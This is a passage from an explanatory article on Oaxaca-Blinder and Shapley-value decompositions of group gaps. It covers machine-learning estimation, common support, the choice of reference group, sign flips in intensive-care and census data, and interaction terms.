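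Quintas-Martinez and colleagues then applied the method to 18,137 men and 14,382 women in the 2015 US Current Population Survey. They used 40 percent of the data to fit the models, 10 percent to calibrate the classifier and 50 percent for the estimates. On average, the women earned $7.91 an hour, or 24 percent, less than the men. The women had slightly more education, which narrowed the gap, but their different occupations widened it by slightly more. These two effects nearly cancel, so most of the gap is a structure effect. For example, among college graduates in management, women earned $13.77 an hour less than men.

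This result is more informative than a composition effect near zero would have been. However, the survey has no measure of work experience, so differences in experience may account for some of the structure effect. The split into education and occupation also has a causal meaning only if education comes before occupation and no unmeasured factor that differs between the groups affects both the features and pay.

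Quintero and colleagues group this paper with Flachaire and Picard's and one by Mao and colleagues (2025). All three fit the functions of an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition with machine learning and work out how the estimates behave in large samples. The approach can also estimate distributions as well as averages. If the outcome is 1 for people who earn less than 15 dollars and 0 for everyone else, the crossed average is the share of low earners, and repeating this at many thresholds gives a crossed distribution. *High‐Dimensional Oaxaca–Blinder Decomposition With an Application to Gender and Hukou Discrimination* (2026) estimates such distributions for workers in China, using many features at once. Hukou is China's household registration system.

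### People without counterparts

Predicting what A's workers would earn under B's function requires B to have workers with similar features, and no correction can make up for their absence. Economists call this requirement *common support*, or overlap.

Suppose that, in the wage example, A's workers are spread evenly from 6 to 14 years of experience and B's from 2 to 10. Mean experience is still 10 years in A and 6 in B, and the wage gap is still 8 dollars. But half of A's workers have more than 10 years, and nobody in B does. The linear equation extends B's line and predicts an average of 15 dollars for those workers. A decision tree predicts the average of the nearest group of training cases, so its prediction stays flat at about 13 dollars beyond 10 years. Reweighting alone uses only B's workers with 6 to 10 years, who earn 11 dollars on average.

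| Method for A's workers beyond 10 years | Crossed average | Composition effect | Structure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend B's line | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Decision tree, flat beyond 10 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Reweight B's workers | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Assume no difference in pay (trimming) | 15.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The line and the tree fit B's workers equally well, so we can't choose between them by testing predictive accuracy within B. The doubly robust formula doesn't help either, because it corrects the tree with residuals from B's workers, which are already close to zero. A larger sample from the same two groups wouldn't change any of the four rows.

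The last row shows *trimming*, in which the analyst sets aside people who have too few counterparts. Flachaire and Picard point out that this amounts to assuming these people would earn the same under either group's function, so they add nothing to the structure effect. (If the analyst drops them from the data instead, the gap shrinks from 8 to 5 dollars, with a composition effect of 2 and a structure effect of 3.) Analysts often trim people whose estimated probability of belonging to the reference group is below 1 or 5 percent, but there is no agreed threshold.

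The problem can be severe in real data. Flachaire and Picard cite a study by Strittmatter and Wunsch of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. With only the ten features that best predicted men's pay, 55 percent of women in the private sector had no comparable man, and the results depended on how the researchers trimmed the data. More data often makes the problem worse, because analysts use it to add features, and each one makes an exact counterpart harder to find. Linear decompositions had the same problem, but it went largely unnoticed because they never divide by a small probability.

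Using B's function requires B's data to cover A's range of features, but not the reverse. If A's workers had 4 to 8 years of experience and B's had 2 to 10, using B's function would require no extrapolation, but using A's would.

### A reference that depends on each group's share

Flachaire and Picard's own proposal is to change the reference. Building on a 1988 paper by the economist David Neumark, they average the two groups' functions separately for each combination of features, weighted by each group's share of the people who have it. If e(x) is A's share among people with features x, the reference is

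e(x) × f_A(x) + (1 − e(x)) × f_B(x)

This is the average pay of everyone with those features, as if they had pooled their earnings and divided them equally. Suppose the two groups in the experience example are equally large. At 8 years of experience, A's workers earn 14 dollars, B's earn 11 and the reference is 12.5. The structure effect now has two parts, A's advantage over the reference and B's shortfall from it. It equals

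E[(D − e(X)) (Y − m(X))] / (π (1 − π))

where the average is over everyone, D is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, π is A's share of all the people, and m(X) is the average outcome of everyone with features X. The usual formula with B as the reference divides by 1 − e(X), which becomes unstable when almost everyone with some set of features belongs to A. This one has no such division. It is also the orthogonal formula for this reference, and a model trained on both groups without group membership estimates m(X) directly. The difference between the groups' mean residuals from such a model is therefore this structure effect.

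Flachaire and Picard state in their abstract that the method avoids both trimming and extrapolation. The calculation does avoid both, but the result can be much the same as under trimming. At 12 years of experience everyone belongs to A, so the reference is A's own pay and the difference is zero, as it is under trimming. In the experience example the structure effect is 1.5 dollars, the same as in the last row of the table. The weighted reference has the advantage that it changes smoothly as counterparts become scarce, and the analyst has no threshold to choose.

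A drawback of the weighted reference is that the structure effect shrinks as the features become better at separating the groups, even if they have nothing to do with pay. Flachaire and Picard give the example of adding hair length to a study of men's and women's pay. Apart from estimation problems, this leaves the structure effect unchanged when either group is the reference, but moves it toward zero under the weighted reference. The shrinkage factor is 1 − R², where R² is the average of e(X) in A minus its average in B. In the experience example these averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so R² is 0.5 and the structure effect is half of the 3-dollar average pay difference among workers with counterparts.

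Flachaire and Picard recommend publishing R² with the result and leaving out features that predict the group but not the outcome. This advice conflicts with common practice in machine learning, where analysts often include every available feature and leave the selection to the training algorithm. The weighted reference also doesn't always give the smallest structure effect. In one of Flachaire and Picard's constructed cases, where the pay difference is positive for some types of people and negative for others, the structure effect is 0.2 with either group as the reference and 0.344 with the weighted one.

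In the experience example, it would be more informative to report that half of A's workers have counterparts in B and earn 3 dollars more than those counterparts, and that the data contain no comparison for the other half.

### Checks that reveal trouble

Most of these problems leave the model's overall accuracy intact, so the analyst has to look for them separately. Several checks are cheap:

- Compare average predictions with average outcomes in the reference group, using data held out from the fitting, and do it separately for the people who most resemble the other group. The regularised hospital model is right on average but 1.4 points too low for high-risk patients.
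- Look at the size of the doubly robust correction. In the hospital example it is 0.6 points against an uncorrected composition effect of 1.5, so the answer depends heavily on the weights.
- Average the weights over the reference group. The result should be close to 1. In the experience example it is 0.5, because half of A's workers have no counterpart in B.
- Apply the weights to the reference group's features and compare the means with the other group's. B's reweighted workers average 8 years of experience, while A's average 10.
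- Plot the classifier's probabilities for both groups and count the people near 0 or 1. A classifier that separates the groups almost perfectly is a sign that the comparison has little support.
- Add up the share of the total weight that falls on the heaviest 1 percent of people. If it is large, a few unusual cases may determine the result.
- Refit with a different kind of model. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* notes that many studies rely on one model chosen in advance. If a line and a tree predict equally well within B but give crossed averages of 13 and 12, they are probably extrapolating.
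- Repeat the analysis with new random splits and with several trimming thresholds.
- Repeat it with the other group as the reference, since Quintero and colleagues found that flexible models reversed the sign of an effect more often than linear ones.

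## Choosing the reference group or order

The wage example used B as the reference group. With A as the reference, the analyst puts B's mean experience into A's equation and gets m(f_A, P_B) = 2 + 1.5 × 6 = 11. The composition effect is then 17 − 11 = 6 and the structure effect is 11 − 9 = 2. Experience now accounts for three-quarters of the 8-dollar gap instead of half, although the data and the equations are the same.

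Choosing a reference group amounts to choosing an order. The analyst starts with B's average pay of 9 dollars and reaches A's 17 by switching the population and the function, one after the other:

| Order of switching | Start | Halfway | End | Composition effect | Structure effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, then function (B as reference) | 9 | 13 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Function, then population (A as reference) | 9 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 2 |

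If the population changes first, B's equation still sets pay when A's workers arrive, so each of their four extra years adds $1 to pay. If the function changes first, each of those years adds $1.50. Economists call this path dependence the index number problem, because price indexes have the same difficulty. Measured inflation depends on whether the statistician prices the old year's basket of goods or the new year's.

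### The interaction term

The two composition effects differ by

(mean_A − mean_B) × (slope_A − slope_B) = 4 × 0.5 = 2

The interaction term is the extra 50 cents per year of experience in A's equation, multiplied by the four extra years. It exists only because A's workers have both more experience and a better return on it, so there is no obvious reason to credit it to either. With several features, the interaction term is the sum of one such product per feature, and the products can offset each other. The intercepts don't appear in it, so if A's workers earned 5 dollars more than B's at every level of experience, the order would make no difference.

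For a curved function or a machine-learning model, the interaction comes from the four averages:

m(f_A, P_A) − m(f_A, P_B) − m(f_B, P_A) + m(f_B, P_B)

This is 17 − 11 − 13 + 9 = 2 in the wage example and 6.8 − 4.4 − 5.2 + 3.1 = 0.3 points in the hospital example.

Some analysts report the interaction separately. Hlavac, who wrote a package for such decompositions in the statistics language R, gives the three-part version as follows, with the wage example's numbers added:

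- Endowments: (mean_A − mean_B) × slope_B = 4.
- Coefficients: (intercept_A − intercept_B) + mean_B × (slope_A − slope_B) = −1 + 3 = 2.
- Interaction: (mean_A − mean_B) × (slope_A − slope_B) = 2.

This three-part split still depends on a reference group, because it measures both changes from B's position. Measured from A's position, the three parts are 6, 4 and −2, so even the sign of the interaction depends on the starting point. The interaction is also hard to interpret. *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials* (Cotton, 1988) mentions one attempt by the economist Stanley Masters, who compared the earnings of black and white men and took the interaction as a measure of discrimination against black men with above-average education and skills. That interpretation has no obvious equivalent for two hospitals.

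The interaction can be arbitrarily large relative to the gap. Quintero and colleagues construct an example in which the gap is 1, but the composition effect is 11 with one group as the reference and −9 with the other. The slopes, 0.055 and −0.045, differ by only 0.1, but the group means are 200 units apart, so the interaction has a magnitude of 20.

### Compromise references

Economists who study pay have often tried to choose the reference group by asking what everyone would earn without discrimination. In 1973, Oaxaca proposed that either women's current pay structure would also apply to men, or men's would apply to women. Oaxaca estimated both and treated the results as a range. Oaxaca (2007) later explained in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women* that using the men's equation implies that employers pay men correctly and underpay women, while using the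 women's equation implies that they pay women correctly and overpay men.

Cotton objected to both assumptions in the case of black and white workers. If the black pay structure were non-discriminatory, ending discrimination would lower white workers' pay and do nothing for black workers. If the white pay structure were non-discriminatory, white workers would lose nothing. Cotton argued that underpaying one group subsidises overpaying the other, so fair pay must lie between the two structures.

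A reference in between can be a weighted average of the two equations. If A's equation gets weight w and B's gets 1 − w, the composition effect in the wage example is

4 × (w × 1.5 + (1 − w) × 1) = 4 + 2w

The analyst can therefore obtain any figure from 4 to 6 by choosing w. In 1983, Cordelia Reimers gave the two equations equal weight, which assumes that fair pay is halfway between the two. In a linear model, equal weighting gives the same split as averaging the two orders. Cotton weighted each equation by the group's share of the workforce, assuming that fair pay would be closer to what the majority already earns.

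David Neumark in 1988, and Oaxaca and Ransom in work published from 1988 to 1994, proposed fitting a single regression to both groups and using its coefficients as the reference. This assumes that, without discrimination, everyone's pay would depend on their features as it does in the workforce as a whole. A variant adds an indicator for group membership to the pooled regression but leaves that indicator's coefficient out of the reference.

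To compare the results, suppose that 90 percent of all workers are in A and that experience has a standard deviation of 2 years within each group:

| Reference | Slope | Composition effect | Structure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's equation | 1.00 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Equal weights (Reimers) | 1.25 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Workforce shares (Cotton) | 1.45 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Pooled regression with group indicator | 1.45 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
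| A's equation | 1.50 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Pooled regression (Neumark, Oaxaca and Ransom) | 1.60 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The pooled regression without a group indicator gives a steeper slope than either group's own equation, and a composition effect outside the range from 4 to 6. It attributes part of the pay difference between similar workers to experience, just as a machine-learning model trained on both groups without group membership attributes part of it to the workers' features. Giesecke and Jann describe this in *Decomposition methods* as omitted variable bias, which moves part of the unexplained difference into the explained part.

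*Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions* (Elder, Goddeeris and Haider, 2010) likewise shows that the common pooled method systematically overstates the contribution of the features. They recommend the coefficient on a group indicator as a single measure of the unexplained gap (2.2 in the example). Oaxaca called the pooled reference "particularly appealing" in 2007, but the objection seems decisive if the structure effect is meant to measure how differently similar workers fare. The same shrinkage affects Flachaire and Picard's weighted reference.

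Any compromise reference divides the structure effect into two parts. Under equal weights, the reference equation is 2.5 + 1.25 × experience, which would pay A's workers 15 dollars on average and B's workers 10. A's workers actually earn 17 and B's earn 9. Oaxaca calls A's 2-dollar excess favouritism and B's 1-dollar shortfall pure discrimination. This division depends even more on the weights. With workforce shares as weights, favouritism falls to 0.40 dollars and discrimination rises to 1.80.

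Cotton's proposal is also slightly inconsistent with its own assumption that ending discrimination would leave the total wage bill unchanged. In the example, 90 percent of workers would lose 40 cents and 10 percent would gain 1.80, so average pay would fall by 18 cents. The discrepancy is w(1 − w) times the interaction term, so it is zero only if the interaction is zero. A pooled regression keeps average pay unchanged because its errors average zero over the whole workforce.

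Weighting by workforce shares can also mislead. The structure effect of 4, with B as the reference, is the average pay difference for workers with the same experience as A's. The structure effect of 2, with A as the reference, is the average difference for workers with the same experience as B's. The average over all workers is therefore 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. Cotton's weights give 2.2, well below that average, because they apply A's 90 percent share to the figure for B's workers. The economist Tymon Słoczyński has developed a version of the decomposition whose unexplained part is the average over all workers, and he discusses the limitations of the Reimers and Cotton versions.

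### How much the choice matters for pay

In Cotton's own data, the result depends heavily on the choice of reference. In a sample of 21,341 white and 2,785 black men from the 1980 US census, white men earned an average of $7.48 an hour and black men $6.04. Differences in skills accounted for 4.6 percent of the gap in log pay with the black equation as the reference and 51.5 percent with the white one. Cotton's compromise gave 49.1 percent, which seems slightly too high, since weights of 90 percent on the white result and 10 percent on the black one would give about 47. Nearly all of the difference between the low and high estimates therefore comes from an assumption about which pay structure is fair.

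The American data of Fortin and colleagues, on men and women aged 35 to 43 in 2000, are less extreme. The gap in log pay is 0.233, and the composition effect is 0.197 with the men's equation, 0.136 with the women's, 0.167 with a weighted average of the two and 0.142 with a pooled regression that includes a group indicator. Most of the difference between the men's and women's figures comes from work experience, which contributes 0.137 at men's returns and 0.087 at women's. The structure effect is an insignificant 0.036 with the men's equation, so an analyst who reported only that result could conclude that the measured features explain the gap. With the women's equation, the structure effect is 0.097 with a standard error of 0.016, which does not support that conclusion.

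There is a little evidence on which reference is best. *A test of the measures of non-discriminatory wages* (1992) compared the candidates using estimates of how wage discrimination affects employment. Measures reflecting the numbers of majority and minority workers appeared superior to Oaxaca's approach. This supports something like Cotton's weights for pay, but it can't be carried over to other subjects, where Quintero and colleagues point out that there may be no equivalent of "pay without discrimination". For example, if two hospitals treat patients differently, there is no particular reason to think that the right treatment is a 50–50 mixture of the two.

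### When the two references disagree about the sign

Composition effects of 4 and 6 both support the conclusion that A's greater experience widens the gap. Quintero and colleagues looked for cases where the features appear to widen the gap under one reference but narrow it under the other.

The study compared the death rates of men and women in the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The features were age, type of intensive-care unit, and heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output at admission. To imitate the range of data that different analysts might have, the study used 139 subsets of the patients. Some were medically meaningful, such as patients in one quartile of heart rate or one decile of age, and 100 were random samples of half or 30 percent of the patients.

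They then fitted five kinds of model to the men and women in each subset: linear regression, logistic regression, a small neural network, the gradient-boosting program XGBoost, and TabPFN, a transformer with 25 million parameters pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data. A *sign flip* is a composition or structure effect that is positive with one reference and negative with the other.

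| Model | Subsets with any flip | Composition effect flips | Structure effect flips | Subsets with a significant flip (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 11 | 17 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 42 | 49 | 17 |
| XGBoost | 62 | 33 | 47 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 33 | 56 | 19 |

The sign flipped in 19 percent of the subsets with linear regression and in 55 percent with TabPFN. The last column is a better guide to how often an analyst would reach opposite conclusions, since an effect near zero can change sign without affecting the conclusion. But even that column can overstate the frequency, because Quintero and colleagues counted a flip as significant even when only one of the two estimates differed significantly from zero. The analyst might then conclude that the features widen the gap with one reference and be unable to tell with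 the other. The random samples also share many patients, so the 139 subsets are far from independent tests.

Some of the extra flips with flexible models may be estimation error, because Quintero and colleagues averaged the models' predictions directly, without the cross-fitting and doubly robust correction described earlier. The experiment shows that replacing a linear equation with a better predictor doesn't remove the problem, but it's less certain whether doing so makes the problem worse.

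#### One subset in detail

Among the 816 patients with moderately raised heart rates, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. With women as the reference, linear regression gives a composition effect of 0.021 (standard error 0.007) and a structure effect of 0.014. A doctor might conclude that the men arrived in worse condition, and look into what happened before admission. With men as the reference, the composition effect is −0.007 (standard error 0.011) and the structure effect is 0.042. This composition effect suggests that the men's condition on arrival gave them no disadvantage, or even a slight advantage.

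The published coefficients indicate where the disagreement comes from. The men in this subset were on average 3.9 years older than the women. In the women's equation, each year of age adds about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of death, so age contributes roughly 0.015 to the composition effect. Age has almost no effect in the men's equation. A higher temperature also slightly raises the risk in the women's equation but lowers it in the men's. Age probably does affect the risk for men in intensive care, and with a few hundred patients of each sex, part of the difference between the equations may be due to chance.

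The other models disagree in a different way:

| Model | Composition effect, women as reference | Composition effect, men as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.021 | −0.007 |
| Logistic regression | 0.026 | −0.006 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| XGBoost | 0.004 | 0.029 |
| TabPFN | 0.012 | 0.023 |

The composition effect is larger with women as the reference in the two regressions, and with men as the reference in the three flexible models. It keeps its sign here in all three flexible models, but the structure effect changes sign in the neural network, from 0.033 to −0.018.

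#### Flips without sampling error

Quintero and colleagues also show that flips can occur even with no sampling error and exactly correct linear equations. Their invented example has two groups of adults, one with better access to care. The better-served group has an average body mass index (BMI) of 25, and its blood pressure is 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI. The other group has an average BMI of 27, and its blood pressure is 100 + 1.4 × BMI. The better-served group's average blood pressure is 2.4 units lower.

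With the better-served group as the reference, the composition effect is −2.0 and the structure effect is −0.4. With the other group as the reference, they are −2.8 and +0.4. The two lines cross at a BMI of 26, halfway between the group averages. The better-served group has lower blood pressure than the other group at a BMI of 27 and higher blood pressure at a BMI of 25, so both structure effects are correct, but for people with different BMIs.

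In a linear model with a single feature, switching the reference group changes the sign of the structure effect if the two groups' lines cross between the group means. In the wage example, the sign stays the same because the lines cross at 2 years of experience, well below both means. The composition effect changes sign only if the slopes have opposite signs, which in this example would mean that experience raises pay in one group and lowers it in the other.

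#### Why half of all possible equations flip

To find out whether the composition effect changes sign between reference groups only when the slopes are unusual, Quintero and colleagues calculated the share of possible linear equations that produce such a flip. They first rescaled every feature so that its mean is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, which is possible whenever the means differ. The composition effect is then the sum of the reference group's slopes. If each slope is equally likely to take any value between −M and M, independently in each group, both groups' sums are as likely to be positive as negative, so their signs differ exactly half the time. This result holds for any M and any number of features.

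After the rescaling, the structure effect equals the difference in intercepts with one reference, and that difference plus the sum of the slope differences with the other. Its sign flips between references when the sum of the slope differences has the opposite sign to the intercept difference and is larger in magnitude. This happens a quarter of the time with one feature. The sum tends to grow in magnitude as features are added, so the share of sign flips passes 40 percent and approaches half.

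These figures are shares of a parameter space and do not predict how often flips occur in real data. Real equations differ from random ones in ways that prevent many flips. For instance, most risk factors for death apply to both sexes, so the slopes usually agree in sign. That probably explains why the composition effect in the linear models flipped in only 11 of the 139 intensive-care subsets.

The structure effect can't change sign with the choice of reference group if the group with the higher intercept also gains more from its features at both groups' means. For example, men may have both higher starting pay and a higher return to experience. This condition held in 182 of 400 comparisons that Quintero and colleagues made with US census data, but in none of the intensive-care subsets. They suggest that unrecorded illness may be one reason. If such illness causes many deaths in one group,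 that group can have a high death rate that depends only weakly on the recorded features.

The census data covered 871,849 full-time workers in 2016. Within single states and industries, Quintero and colleagues compared men with women, black workers with white workers, and native-born workers with immigrants:

- For income, linear regression produced flips in 35 of 217 comparisons and gradient boosting in 29, so the flexible model did slightly better here.
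- For health insurance, linear regression produced flips in 60 of 183 comparisons, logistic regression in 77 and gradient boosting in 97. (The published breakdown for gradient boosting repeats the income figures and can't add up to 97, so that count is doubtful.)

In the linear models, 11 of the 35 income flips and 33 of the 60 insurance flips were significant at the 5 percent level, against 2 of 27 in intensive care. The income and insurance samples were larger, which probably made it easier to tell that an effect wasn't zero. So an analyst with a lot of data is more likely to get a statistically significant result from one reference that the other contradicts.

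### When the question fixes the order

Sometimes the question determines which side to hold fixed, so the analyst doesn't have to choose. Suppose Hospital A wants to know how much its death rate would fall if it treated its patients the way Hospital B treats its own. The patients stay the same and the care changes, so the rate falls from 6.8 to 5.2 percent. This 1.6-point drop is the structure effect with B as the reference. The other structure effect, 1.3 points, applies to B's patients, whom A doesn't treat.

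Hospital A might also ask how its death rate would change if a new referral rule gave it B's mix of patients. With care unchanged, the rate falls by 2.4 points, from 6.8 to 4.4 percent. Both answers are right, but they add up to 4.0 points, more than the 3.7-point gap, because they use different references and both include the 0.3 points of interaction. The hospital can use each figure for the decision it addresses, but it can't present them as the two parts of the gap.

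Quintero and colleagues doubt that either direction is more natural than the other in the hospital case. They seem right if the only question is why the death rates differ, but less so if the hospital is deciding what to change.

The question determines which function to apply to which population. Fortin and colleagues ask, for example, what would happen if employers paid women like men, which requires applying the men's function to the women's features. Estimating what workers would earn at 2000 pay rates if they had the characteristics of workers in 1980 requires applying the later function to the earlier population.

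Practical considerations can also favour one order. Cotton reports that Masters thought it more realistic to imagine black workers receiving the white pay structure than the reverse, because a small group could move to the majority's pay scale without changing it much. The order in which the changes happened may also settle the choice. If a company introduces a new pay scale in January and replaces half its staff in March, the analyst can get the crossed average from February's payroll.

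Quintero and colleagues found that studies of pay gaps use men, women or some combination as the reference, and that many papers in several fields report a single reference without explaining why. They recommend always reporting results with each group as the reference. This takes little extra work, since the analyst already has both equations, and it makes it harder to pick whichever reference gives the preferred answer.

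## Averaging over both orders with the Shapley value

Reporting both references gives two splits of the same gap, such as $4 and $4 or $6 and $2 in the wage example. Comparing pay gaps across thirty industries usually requires a single figure for each effect. The Shapley value provides one by averaging over the orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group of people earn together when each person's contribution depends on who else takes part.

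### Players and marginal contributions

In a decomposition, a *player* is a factor that the analyst can switch from its B version to its A version. Here there are two players, the population and the function. Every set of switched players has a *value*, which is the average outcome after the analyst has switched those players and left the others alone. The values are the four averages from before:

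| Players switched | Value | Wage example |
|---|---|---|
| None | m(f_B, P_B) | 9 |
| Population | m(f_B, P_A) | 13 |
| Function | m(f_A, P_B) | 11 |
| Both | m(f_A, P_A) | 17 |

A player's *marginal contribution* is the change in value when the analyst switches it, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over both orders. Switching the population adds 4 dollars if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. Switching the function adds 2 dollars if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. The two values add up to the 8-dollar gap. In the hospital example, the same calculation attributes 2.25 points to the patients and 1.45 to the care.

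With n players there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the usual formula groups the orders that give the same marginal contribution. Write v(S) for the value when the analyst has switched the players in the set S, and |S| for the number of players in it. Player i receives

the sum, over every set S without i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two players, both weights are 1/2. With three, a player's contribution is weighted 1/3 when the player comes first, 1/3 when the player comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two other players that could come first when the player is second.

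### Why the axioms give 5 and 3

Shapley proved that only one rule meets a short list of conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the players' shares add up to the whole gap.
- *Symmetry*: two players that add the same amount in every situation receive the same share.
- *Null player*: a player that never changes the value receives nothing.
- *Linearity*: if the outcome is the sum of two amounts, such as base pay and bonuses, a player's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

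(The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics has only three axioms, because Shapley's own version of efficiency also covers null players.)

The wage example is small enough to show why only one answer remains. Starting from B's 9 dollars, switching the population alone adds 4, switching the function alone adds 2, and switching both adds 8. Linearity allows the analyst to divide those 8 dollars into three amounts and deal with each separately:

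1. Four dollars appear whenever the population has changed. The function makes no difference to them, so the population receives all 4.
2. Two dollars appear whenever the function has changed, and the function receives both.
3. The last 2 dollars appear only when both have changed. This is the interaction term. The two players are interchangeable here, so each receives 1.

The population therefore gets 4 + 1 = 5 and the function gets 2 + 1 = 3. The same steps work for any two functions and populations:

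composition = m(f_B, P_A) − m(f_B, P_B) + interaction / 2

structure = m(f_A, P_B) − m(f_B, P_B) + interaction / 2

Using a single reference group satisfies every axiom except symmetry. Using B as the reference, for example, assigns the whole interaction term to the function and none of it to the population. Choosing a single reference therefore requires a reason to treat the population and the function differently. A hospital deciding whether to change its care has such a reason, but an analyst who only wants to describe the gap may not.

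### What the averaged effects measure

For linear equations, averaging the two composition effects is the same as averaging the two slopes:

composition = (mean_A − mean_B) × (slope_A + slope_B) / 2 = 4 × 1.25 = 5

This is Reimers's midpoint reference. It extends to machine-learning models if the reference function gives each person the average of the predictions from the two groups' models. Averaging the coefficients of two logistic regressions is not equivalent, because their predictions don't change in proportion to the coefficients.

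The averaged structure effect is the mean difference between the two functions in a mixed population where each group has half the weight. In the wage example, this population has 8 years of experience on average. At 8 years, A's equation gives 14 dollars and B's gives 11, a difference of 3 dollars. The groups have equal weight even if one is much larger. If 90 percent of workers are in A, the difference between the equations averaged over all workers is 3.80 dollars, as before, but the Shapley value is still 3.

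The figures of 5 and 3 can also arise when a single company moves steadily from B's figures to A's over ten years, with average experience, the slope and the intercept all changing in step. Over a short enough period the interaction is negligible, so the analyst can split each period's change in pay without choosing an order. The slope averages 1.25 over the ten years, and the small composition effects add up to exactly 5 dollars. This makes precise Kitagawa's argument that average weights suit rates and populations that change together. If the company instead introduced A's pay equation first and only later hired more experienced workers, the split would be 6 and 2.

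### How the method entered economics

Economists who study inequality often face a harder version of the problem, with three or more factors and an outcome, such as an inequality index, that doesn't split into a separate part for each factor. In a 1999 working paper, published in a journal in 2013, Anthony Shorrocks proposed treating each factor as a player and averaging its contribution over all the orders. Chantreuil and Trannoy proposed a similar procedure at about the same time in *Inequality Decomposition Values*.

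Chantreuil and Trannoy found that Shapley's proof doesn't carry over directly, because the games that inequality indices produce don't satisfy its linearity assumption. They instead used a *potential function*, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 1989. It gives every set of players a number, called its potential, chosen so that the drops in potential from removing each player separately add up to the set's value. In the wage example (measured from B's 9 dollars), the potential is 4 for the population alone, 2 for the function alone and 7 for both. Removing the population from the pair lowers the potential by 7 − 2 = 5, and removing the function lowers it by 7 − 4 = 3, which are again the Shapley values.

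Devicienti (2008), in *Shapley-Value Decompositions of Changes in Wage Distributions*, extended the method to the regression-based decompositions that labour economists use. The three factors are workers' measured characteristics, the returns to those characteristics and everything unmeasured, so there are six possible orders. Kimhi and Hanuka-Taflia (2018), in *What drives the convergence in male and female wage distributions in Israel?*, used a similar division for 1995 to 2008, when average pay rose faster for women and pay inequality fell faster among men.

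Economists don't quite agree on how common the method is. Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, described it as widely used in many areas. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, called it "an underused tool", though common in some parts of economics. They recommend it especially for structural models, which simulate people's decisions and so rarely have effects that simply add up. The recent applications they list include racial differences in wealth and the take-up of disability insurance.

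The main practical difficulty is the number of values to compute. Two players need four values and ten need 1,024, and in a structural model each value may require solving the model again. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping the factors to reduce the number. They also warn that a factor's percentage share can mislead when some contributions are negative, because the other shares may then add up to more than 100 percent.

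### When the two orders have opposite signs

Quintero and colleagues object that a small positive average can come from two small positive effects or from two large effects of opposite sign, and a researcher may want to know which.

Their own intensive-care data provide a case. Among the patients with moderately raised heart rates, the men's death rate was 0.035 higher than the women's. The table below sets the linear-regression results beside an invented case with the same averages:

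| | Women as reference | Men as reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, composition | 0.021 | −0.007 | 0.007 |
| Intensive care, structure | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Invented case, composition | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Invented case, structure | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.028 |

A doctor who saw only the last column would conclude in both cases that the men's condition on arrival accounts for about a fifth of the gap. That is a fair summary of the invented case, but not of the intensive-care data, where the men's condition accounts for 60 percent of the gap under one reference and appears to have slightly helped them under the other.

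The average also affects what looks statistically significant. The composition effect with women as the reference is clearly above zero. But if the two estimates, with standard errors of 0.007 and 0.011, were independent, their average of 0.007 would have a standard error of about 0.0065, and the usual test couldn't distinguish it from zero. (They aren't exactly independent, because both use the same patients' features. A bootstrap that recomputes the average in every draw would give the right figure.)

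The composition effect still depends on the model after averaging. For the same patients, it is 0.007 with linear regression, 0.010 with logistic regression, about 0.017 with XGBoost and TabPFN, and 0.027 with the neural network. These estimates range from a fifth of the gap to more than three-quarters of it.

Averaging gives an odd result in the blood-pressure example too, where the structure effects of −0.4 and +0.4 average to zero. An analyst could easily conclude that the two groups have the same blood pressure at the same BMI, which is true only at the BMI where the lines cross.

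Quintero and colleagues describe the average as combining "two questionable quantities". That seems too harsh, since both quantities can be correct. The problem arises when an analyst publishes only their mean.

### The interaction term that goes unreported

Biewen's objection applies even when the signs agree. Biewen proves that a decomposition gives the same answer in every order only if all the interaction terms are zero. Path dependence is therefore a sign that the factors interact, and averaging over the orders hides this from the reader.

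East Germany after reunification in 1990 is an extreme case. Unemployment rose steeply, and so did the income gap between people with and without jobs. Under the nearly socialist income structure of 1990, the higher unemployment would have had almost no effect on the income distribution, because the unemployed weren't much poorer. Under the income structure of a few years later, its effect was very large. Averaging the two would attribute roughly half of the large effect to unemployment, which is wrong for both periods.

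Biewen also studied the rise in income inequality in Germany between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006, with three factors: the labour-market returns to household characteristics, the tax system, and everything else. Each figure below is a percentage of the total rise in inequality:

| Factor | Changed alone | Range over the six orders | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-market returns | 35 | 22 to 35 | 29 |
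| Tax system | 25 | 13 to 28 | 20 |

Together, the first two factors account for 48 percent of the rise, although their separate effects add up to 60 percent. The 12-point difference is a negative interaction, which Biewen was able to explain. The changes in returns moved more people to the bottom of the income distribution, where households usually pay no income tax, so the tax cuts affected fewer people and widened inequality less. A finance ministry would want to know that the effect of its reform depended on the labour market, but the figures of 29 and 20 don't show this.

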